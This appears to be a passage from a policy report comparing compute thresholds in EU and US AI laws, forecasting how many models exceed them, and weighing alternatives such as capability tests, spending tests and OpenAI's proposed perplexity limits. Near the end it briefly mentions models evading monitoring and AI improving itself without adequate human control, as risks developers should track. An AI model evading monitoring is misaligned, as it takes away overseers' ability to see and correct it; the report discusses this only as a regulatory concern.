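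The Commission explained that some of its original examples were research models from universities and nonprofits, which did not represent the models the Act should cover. The final guidelines use eight examples with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained using 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The new threshold fits these examples much better than the old one. A developer can still show that a particular model above it is too narrow to be general-purpose.

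### Where 10²⁵ came from and who wants it higher

Erben and colleagues think that EU legislators probably chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models at the time. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The threshold was therefore just below the frontier and covered very few models. A month earlier, France, Germany and Italy had opposed any binding rules for such models.

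By 2025 France and Germany, the two largest EU countries, were asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned of its dangers, also supported revising the threshold and wanted developers to be able to rebut it. The AI Act already allowed rebuttal, but the Commission had published its guidelines on the procedure only twelve days before Bertuzzi's article.

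Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They thought that 10²⁵ would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that the Commission should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They were much less certain how many models the existing threshold would capture, and their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

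The experts' argument for a higher threshold does not depend on the French and German governments' commercial reason for wanting one. If the Commission has a small staff and hundreds of models to examine, it may examine the most dangerous ones badly. The recommendation is weak in assuming that staff will be limited. Erben and colleagues ask how many models the regulator can evaluate thoroughly, and the case for exactly 10²⁶ is incomplete without that figure.

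The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. It planned to brief member countries on an update in September 2025. The following February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, and that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months.

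The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through a simplification law called the Digital Omnibus, which applied from July 27 according to Mayer Brown (2026). The law changed the list of delegated powers in Article 97 but not the compute threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act from that date on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from the simplification because it could change the number on its own.

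The delay mattered more from August 2, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission therefore began enforcement with a threshold that legislators had chosen for the models of 2023.

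### How 10²⁶ entered American policy

In October 2023, two months before the EU agreement, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report to the government on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

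Officials did not explain in the order how they chose 10²⁶. The threshold was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so the reporting duty would apply to future models rather than existing ones. Similarly, the voluntary promises that leading AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then on the market. Setting the threshold just above the compute used for existing models also let officials start a reporting system before many companies had anything to report.

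The thresholds in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI were to apply only until the Commerce Secretary, after consulting other departments, set new technical conditions. The Secretary was then to update those conditions regularly as needed. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed keeping the threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The order's revision clause was among the most flexible in this field, but the next president could revoke the whole order without Congress.

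California's legislature adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. An early version also covered any later model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This test would have kept the threshold at the same level of capability as algorithms improved, but developers would have had to compare their models with a vague benchmark. The final bill dropped the test and covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Companies that modified a covered model would have faced separate thresholds of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

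Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, while the dollar thresholds would have risen with inflation. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold if algorithms improved, but it could not have extended the bill to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. He was criticizing the use of compute and cost as proxies for danger, so changing the thresholds would not have resolved his objection.

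### California's SB 53

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. It still uses compute to identify frontier models but adds a revenue test for companies. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

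All frontier developers must publish a report before they release a new frontier model. Large frontier developers have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Fine-tuning is extra training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would pass the threshold, even though neither stage would do so alone.

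The rule is harder to apply when two companies are involved. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it, and another downloads it and adds 3 × 10²⁴. The total is just over 10²⁶, so under a literal reading of the rule, the second company now has a frontier model after contributing 3 percent of the compute. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

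By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Its recommendations can therefore cover the $500 million figure as well as the compute threshold. Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before they start training. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards.

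The department can only recommend changes, so if the legislature ignores its advice, the old thresholds stay. Orrick's description of the law as "designed to evolve" therefore fits the advice but not the thresholds. The SEC's four-yearly reviews of its accredited-investor rule have the same weakness. Even if legislators agree with the first recommendations and pass an ordinary bill in 2027, it will normally take effect in January 2028.

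SB 53 also drops the provisions in SB 1047's revision clause that let an agency change the compute threshold by regulation and raised the dollar threshold with inflation. But AI companies' revenue can grow so fast that the lack of indexation hardly matters. For such companies, the revenue test mainly determines how soon the extra duties begin.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The company called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Anthropic was large enough to be covered, so its warning also favored applying the rules to more of its competitors. But Newsom had raised much the same concern about smaller models when he vetoed SB 1047.

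### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which set more thresholds in dollars. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It separately covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to produce. According to JD Supra, a "large developer" was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, and accredited universities doing academic research were exempt.

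New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier AI bill in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law will take effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's amended RAISE Act keeps the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the cost test for models. It also defines large developers by California's $500 million revenue test instead of by their spending on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

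Switching the test from training spending to revenue could matter more than any change in the numbers. A new company might raise billions of dollars from investors and spend $300 million on training frontier models while having almost no revenue. It would have been a large developer under the original test, but under the new one it has only the lighter duties until its sales grow. A revenue test makes sense if the aim is to spare companies that cannot afford compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The advantage is that developers can use the same definition in both states.

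*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Such an office can usually fill in the details of a law, but a general rulemaking power does not let it replace a number in the statute, so the legislature would have to change the 10²⁶ or $500 million threshold.

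### What federal law could change

Federal law could override both state laws. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so removing these thresholds would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that they conflict with existing federal law. When Hochul signed the amended act three months later, Cooley still described the states as leading American AI regulation without federal legislation.

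Both states' laws also take federal standards into account. New York's new office can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance as meeting the duty to report incidents, according to Davis Polk. California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a federal definition where this is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress or a federal agency adopted a different compute threshold, the department would have a reason to recommend it, but the legislature would still have to vote to change the law.

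### The thresholds and their revision clauses

The table includes the two abandoned American measures because their revision clauses gave officials more power than the current state laws do.

| Law or policy | Number | Metric | Who can revise it | What triggers a revision | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Cumulative training compute | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission considers a change necessary | None in the text of July 2026 |
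| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Training compute and type of output | The Commission | Experience, or changes in technology or the market | Raised from 10²² between the draft and final versions |
| California SB 53, frontier model | 10²⁶ | Training compute, including later modifications | The legislature | Yearly recommendations, the first due by January 1, 2027 | None reported |
| California SB 53, large developer | $500 million | Revenue in the previous year | The legislature | The same recommendations | None reported |
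| New York RAISE Act, frontier model | 10²⁶ | Training compute | The legislature | A new bill | Number kept and $100 million cost test dropped in 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, large developer | $500 million | Revenue in the previous year | The legislature | A new bill | Replaced a test of $100 million in computing costs in 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Training compute | The Commerce Secretary | Regular updates as needed | None before the order was revoked in January 2025 |
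| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Training compute and its cost | A state agency for compute, a formula for dollars | Yearly updates | Vetoed in September 2024 |

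## Which way a training-compute threshold should move

The European Commission must decide whether to raise or lower its training-compute threshold, and California's Department of Technology faces the same choice in its yearly recommendations. Good arguments support each direction, and within two years they can lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### Two aims with opposite answers

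Suppose legislators chose 10²⁶ operations because a model trained with that much compute can do things that deserve oversight. Better algorithms then let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many different tests on a single scale and estimated how fast this happens. At their rate of about sixfold a year, the threshold that holds capability constant after two years is

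10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

Now suppose legislators chose 10²⁶ because it covered a handful of the largest models, which was as many as the regulator could examine properly. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold that still covers about the same number of models is

10²⁶ × 5² = 2.5 × 10²⁷

The second answer is 900 times the first. If efficiency improves by a factor of *e* each year and runs grow by a factor of *g*, the second answer will be (*e* × *g*)ᵗ times the first after *t* years. This ratio grows at the same rate as the leading models' effective compute. Researchers use that term for the amount of compute a training run would have needed with an earlier year's algorithms.

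Leaving the threshold unchanged satisfies neither aim. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would be as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10²⁷ today, and its developer would have no duties. The regulator would also have to deal with more models above the threshold each year, many of them well behind the leading models.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

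In April 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and two trained with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites these counts and forecasts how they will grow. The table gives its median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

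| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The simulation starts with the total compute available for AI, which is assumed to grow about 4.1-fold a year. It allocates 40 percent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in later years. It then divides this training compute among large and small runs in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The simulation was run 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as how much of the year's training compute goes to the largest run.

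The intervals contain every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted the model to data from the same years. The forecasts also rest on a database of notable models, which leaves out many obscure ones. On the other hand, some of the models counted are available only in countries such as China, where the EU and American rules do not apply.

The model's median estimates are 23 AI models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, 24 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026 and 27 above 10²⁷ at the end of 2028. These suggest that the threshold would have to rise tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, to hold the count steady. This rate is better for the calculation than the assumed fivefold growth because it also allows for changes in the number of models. It would take the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ in two years, 360 times the level that would hold capability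 constant.

Even that may be too fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The totals include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on social media reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that the largest Claude models used more.

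Counts like Epoch's rely on outside estimates, so if those estimates are too high for other companies as well, fewer models exceed 10²⁶ than the forecasts suggest. Under California's law, Anthropic would not need to publish a report before releasing a leading model that used less than 10²⁶ operations, which is the gap it warned about when it endorsed the law.

The disclosure also bears on a dispute over a draft federal bill that treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs as frontier models. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump on AI, says Anthropic wrote the bill. He objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Six weeks later, he said the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, according to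 EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). By Kaplan's account, some frontier models were less than ten times above the threshold. Sacks has a better case about the future, since the median forecast of the number of models above the threshold more than doubles between 2026 and 2028.

### What the uncertainty changes

Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so estimates of growth rely on indirect evidence. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year over the past decade. More recent Epoch AI figures, reported by Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, show spending on compute growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But companies also use that compute for experiments and for serving customers, so spending can grow much faster than the size of individual runs.

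Kaplan's disclosure suggests a lower rate. If a leading model now takes about 10²⁶ operations to train, training runs have grown fivefold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. With Sacks's figure of 10²⁷, growth would be nearly threefold a year.

The rate at which algorithms become more efficient is also uncertain. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to reach one standard result in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or only about 1.7-fold a year. Their figure is old and concerns a different kind of model, so it is best treated as a low estimate.

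The table shows how far apart the two answers are after two years, starting from a threshold of 10²⁶. The threshold each rate leads to is in brackets.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Runs grow 1.5-fold (2.3 × 10²⁶) | Runs grow 3.2-fold (10²⁷) | Runs grow fivefold (2.5 × 10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (3.5 × 10²⁵) | 6 times | 28 times | 71 times |
| Threefold (1.1 × 10²⁵) | 20 times | 90 times | 225 times |
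| Sixfold (2.8 × 10²⁴) | 81 times | 360 times | 900 times |

The gap is at least sixfold everywhere in the table, so better estimates would change its size but not remove it. They could still change which error matters more. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, which fits a case where efficiency improves quickly and training runs grow slowly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and runs grow 1.5-fold, holding coverage constant requires little more than doubling the threshold in two years, while holding capability constant requires a 36-fold cut. In that case, a frozen threshold would fail mainly by letting increasingly capable models through, rather than by covering more models than the regulator could handle.

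The choice also depends on the duties attached to the threshold. Reporting a model's existence takes little effort and helps officials notice dangers early, so it makes sense to lower the threshold for reporting as algorithms improve. Detailed evaluations take up scarce expert time, which is a reason to raise the threshold for them. A law can set a separate threshold for each duty. Kumar and Manning similarly recommend lighter burdens for less risky models, along with more staff for regulators.

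### Three ways around the count

Changes in how developers build and use models weaken the link between training compute and capability.

The first is the growth of reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. After pretraining, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but o1 had far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's general capability scale and o1 scores 142.5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A later model, o3, scores 149 with about the same pretraining result as GPT-4o, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

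Progress across the industry shows a similar change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing alone does not prove that these changes caused the speedup. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period must therefore have come from something other than pretraining.

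The EU and California both count reinforcement learning towards total training compute, but an operation used for it can add more or less capability than one used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning compute is also harder for outsiders to estimate, because they may not know how much text the model generated during training. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10²⁴ operations just to generate 20 trillion tokens of practice answers.

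The second is distillation. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations on training a model with 500 billion parameters. The company then uses that model to generate 2 trillion tokens of text and trains a second model, with 50 billion parameters, on them. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations and training on it takes 6 × 10²³. Since the European guidelines leave out the training of the original model, the second model counts as 2.6 × 10²⁴, about 1 percent of the first model's total. The second model will usually be less capable than the first, but by much less than that ratio suggests.

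The third change concerns the compute that customers or developers use to run a finished model, which does not add to the training total. A model can reason for longer before answering, or try a problem 100 times and submit the attempt that passes a check. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries were based on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to these methods.

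All three strengthen the case for a lower threshold because they raise what a model can do with a given amount of total training compute. But they help some models more than others. A threshold low enough to catch distilled models would also catch many ordinary models that used the same amount of compute and are much less capable.

### Six designs compared

Each of the following designs holds a different quantity constant and requires somebody to measure it.

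| Design | What stays constant | Who measures it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number indexed to efficiency | Capability at the threshold | Researchers who compare test results | Efficiency estimates differ widely |
| Cutoff relative to the largest run | Roughly the number of new models covered each year | A regulator with the leading developers' figures | One huge run can release everyone else |
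| Limit tied to open-weight models | The lead of closed models over free ones | A regulator, partly from published details | Anyone who publishes a large model can raise it |
| Capability test | Performance on chosen tasks | Developers and outside testers | Results come after training, and tests become too easy |
| Developer-level test | The size or activity of the company | The company and its auditors | Small companies can have dangerous models |
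| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | Developers, on text they keep private | It misses reinforcement learning |

### Indexing the number to efficiency

Under this design, an official would divide the threshold each year by the latest estimate of efficiency gains. The merger threshold follows official statistics on national income, but no official statistics measure algorithmic efficiency. Researchers infer it from test scores and estimates of training compute, and Kaplan says the compute estimates have often been wrong.

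Errors in the chosen rate would also compound. After five years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to about 7 × 10²⁴ at Hernandez and Brown's rate and to about 1.3 × 10²² at the sixfold rate, almost a 600-fold difference.

Another problem is that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his hypothetical example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A regulator that could afford only small experiments would find little improvement and leave the threshold nearly unchanged, although the large models it cared about had become much cheaper to train.

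If the sixfold rate continued, the threshold would fall in less than four years below 10²³, the level at which the European guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose. Kumar and Manning count 54 notable models above that level by the end of 2023, and their database misses many others. Covering a model at that level would serve the law's aim, because it would by then be as capable as a 10²⁶ model is now. But a regulator could hardly supervise so many developers, which suggests that a falling threshold should impose only light duties.

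### A cutoff relative to the largest run

In Kumar and Manning's version of such a cutoff, every three months the regulator would find the largest model trained so far, and new models with at least a tenth of its compute would be covered. They forecast that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90 percent intervals are wide, running from six or seven models to as many as 35. Under a fixed threshold, they forecast that the number covered each year would grow steadily.

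If the regulator published the cutoff at the start of each quarter, developers would know it in advance. But the regulator would need accurate compute figures from the companies to set it. Kaplan says the public estimates of Claude's compute are too high, so a regulator that relied on them might have set the cutoff too high.

Like the international score for large banks, this measure does not capture a danger that grows across the whole field. It can also exempt a model that has not changed. Suppose the largest run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cutoff is a tenth of that, 3 × 10²⁵. If another company then trains a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, the cutoff rises to 3 × 10²⁶, and a model planned at 2 × 10²⁶ that would have been covered before is now exempt.

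A cutoff set relative to the largest training run could easily exempt efficient developers. If the largest run today is about 10²⁷ FLOP, as Sacks suggests, the cutoff would be 10²⁶, and the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less compute than that would be exempt. Legislators could prevent some of these exemptions by capping the cutoff at a fixed level. The number of models above the cap would then grow over time, but this would be necessary to keep powerful models covered.

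### The American rule tied to open-weight models

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework, the worldwide licensing system that BIS has since repealed. It placed requirements on "controlled models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and tied the limit for closed models to the most powerful open ones. Once developers had published open models above 10²⁶ operations, the limit would have risen with them.

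This would have held the closed models' advantage constant. An export license does little to keep a foreign buyer from getting an ability if the buyer can download an equivalent model for free. The lower bound in the computer export controls is based on the same reasoning. BIS could often have estimated an open model's compute from its parameter count and the amount of training data, if the developer published both.

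The rule's weakness is that it would have given outsiders some control over an American limit. Because the rule measured compute rather than ability, a foreign company could have exempted more capable American models by training and publishing a large but mediocre one. A limit of this kind is also unsuitable for laws about accidents or misuse, because publishing a dangerous model doesn't make a similar closed model any safer, and the public may need more protection from both.

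### Testing capabilities directly

A law could cover any model that reaches a certain score on a test or can complete a specified dangerous task. The threshold would then mark the same level of capability even as algorithms improved. It would also account for capability gained through distillation or reinforcement learning.

However, Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy for the leading models within years or even months. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion about abilities relevant to AI research, which are "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Regulators would have to keep replacing the tests and check that each new passing mark was as demanding as the old one.

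The framework of Ho and colleagues can help, because it places models on one scale even if they took different tests. But the scores are too imprecise to classify models reliably near a cutoff. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set the cutoff at 155, nobody could be confident which side the model was on. Another limitation is that the index measures general ability, so a modest score would not rule out skill at one dangerous task.

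A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it gets test results only afterwards, which is too late for rules about securing a model during training. Results also depend on how much compute the testers let the model use and how hard they try to bring out its abilities, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to try hard. Kumar and Manning cite Heim and Koessler's view that compute works as an initial filter to identify models for further scrutiny. A compute threshold used this way leads to some unnecessary tests if it is somewhat too low, but it can leave a dangerous model untested if it is too high.

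### Covering the company instead of the model

A threshold for developers, such as one based on yearly spending on research or computing, avoids having to decide which operations belong to which model. It would count money spent on reinforcement learning and on large models used only to teach smaller ones. Companies already keep accounts that auditors can check. A spending test would also cover developers that California's revenue test misses because they have few sales yet.

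Spending thresholds would still need frequent revision. Josh You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed the company in 2023, but by late 2026 it was spending that much about every nine days.

It is also difficult for outsiders to distinguish compute used for research from compute used for other purposes. Kumar and Manning use an estimate that 40 percent of AI compute went to training in 2024, but mention another estimate of 90 percent. A law that relied on this distinction would need to define it and provide access to company records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute, how well they oversee AI agents and how much of their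 research AI performs.

Many researchers worry that AI could improve itself without adequate human control, and the share of research done by AI is a more direct measure of that danger than training compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. A threshold for that share would keep the same meaning as computing power and spending grew. But Anthropic's estimate uses ratings from its own models, so a regulator would need an independent way to check it.

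Any developer-level test can miss a small company that downloads a powerful open model and removes its safeguards, and can burden a large company whose models are harmless. It is therefore better suited to setting duties that apply to the whole organization, such as security or reporting, than to deciding which model needs an evaluation.

### The perplexity limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different metric. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

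log-perplexity = average of −ln *p*

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity, which researchers also call "loss", of 0.69. Its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better on both measures. OpenAI published log-perplexity results for its models on its internal source code, starting with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

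Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also want developers to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up. Such limits are stricter than the compute thresholds in current laws, which trigger duties but do not stop anyone from training a larger model.

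Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not need to be adjusted as pretraining becomes more efficient. If a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good predictor with a sixth of the operations, perplexity stays the same even though the compute total falls. This is an important advantage, because the need to adjust for efficiency is what makes compute thresholds so hard to index.

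The scores are hard to compare across companies, however, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.25. Both have a total loss of 250, so they predict the passage equally well, yet the second model's score is 25 percent worse. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. OpenAI's test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the company's published curve is partly an artifact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz.

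Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own results, but raised three objections, which 凤凰网 reports in detail.

1. Perplexity misses what a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, compared with 149 for o3. A limit could therefore stop the less capable model first.
2. Developers could game the metric at almost no cost. By adjusting how they train a model, they could make its loss look worse without making the model weaker.
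3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practice, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The first objection does not depend on trusting Anthropic or its competitor OpenAI, because OpenAI's own curve hardly changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The curve has become more informative since then, and Mowshowitz finds a large improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

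Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how much a perplexity limit could achieve despite these faults. It compared open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining results. Their capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the result also applied to the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies under a limit would have a strong reason to improve everything the limit did not cover.

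Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking evasion would reveal some risks that none of the size measures address, because a model that can evade monitoring is dangerous regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

Nobody yet knows which loss would be a safe limit. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this ignorance by making each increase depend on progress in monitoring. A regulator could attach the same condition to a compute threshold or a capability test, so that the limit would rise when developers had shown they could control more powerful models, not merely because such models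 had become cheaper or more common.

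## Who controls revision and how lobbying shapes it

The people who can revise a threshold often have little reason to do so, whether it should be raised or lowered. The table compares the main cases.

| Threshold | Who set it | Who can change it | What triggers a change | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear significant quantities | IAEA, on expert advice | IAEA, in practice with its Board's support | Nothing fixed | None since 1977 |
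| Cash reports | Treasury, 1972 | Treasury | Its own judgment | None nationally; temporary cuts near the border |
| Accredited investors | SEC, 1982 | SEC | Its own judgment, with a review every four years | Dollar figures unchanged; home excluded in 2011 |
| Merger filings | Congress, 1976 | Congress | A formula, every year | Raised once by vote; since 2005 adjusted yearly, nearly always upwards |
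| Enhanced standards for large banks | Congress, 2010 | Congress | A new law | Raised once, fivefold |
| FDIC bank audits | FDIC, 1993 | FDIC | A formula, every two years from 2027 | Raised once, twofold |
| Basel cutoff for G-SIBs | Basel Committee | Basel Committee | Its own judgment; until 2021, a review every three years | None, but the scores are relative |
| American G-SIB coefficients | Fed, 2015 | Fed | Its own judgment | None final; a loosening proposed in 2026 |
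| Computer exports | The president | The president, after reporting to Congress and waiting | The president's judgment | Raised eight times from 1994 to 2006, and again later |
| AI chip exports | BIS, 2022 | BIS | Its own judgment | Tightened in 2023, loosened in January 2026, extended to data centers in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission considers a change necessary | None |
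| California SB 53 | The legislature, 2025 | The legislature | Yearly recommendations, the first due by January 2027 | None |

### Why some thresholds froze and others moved

Four things might explain the difference: how many actors must agree, who pays for a stricter threshold, how well the affected interests are organized, and whether the law sets a date or formula for revision. A dozen cases are too few to show which matters most, but they are enough to rule out some simple explanations.

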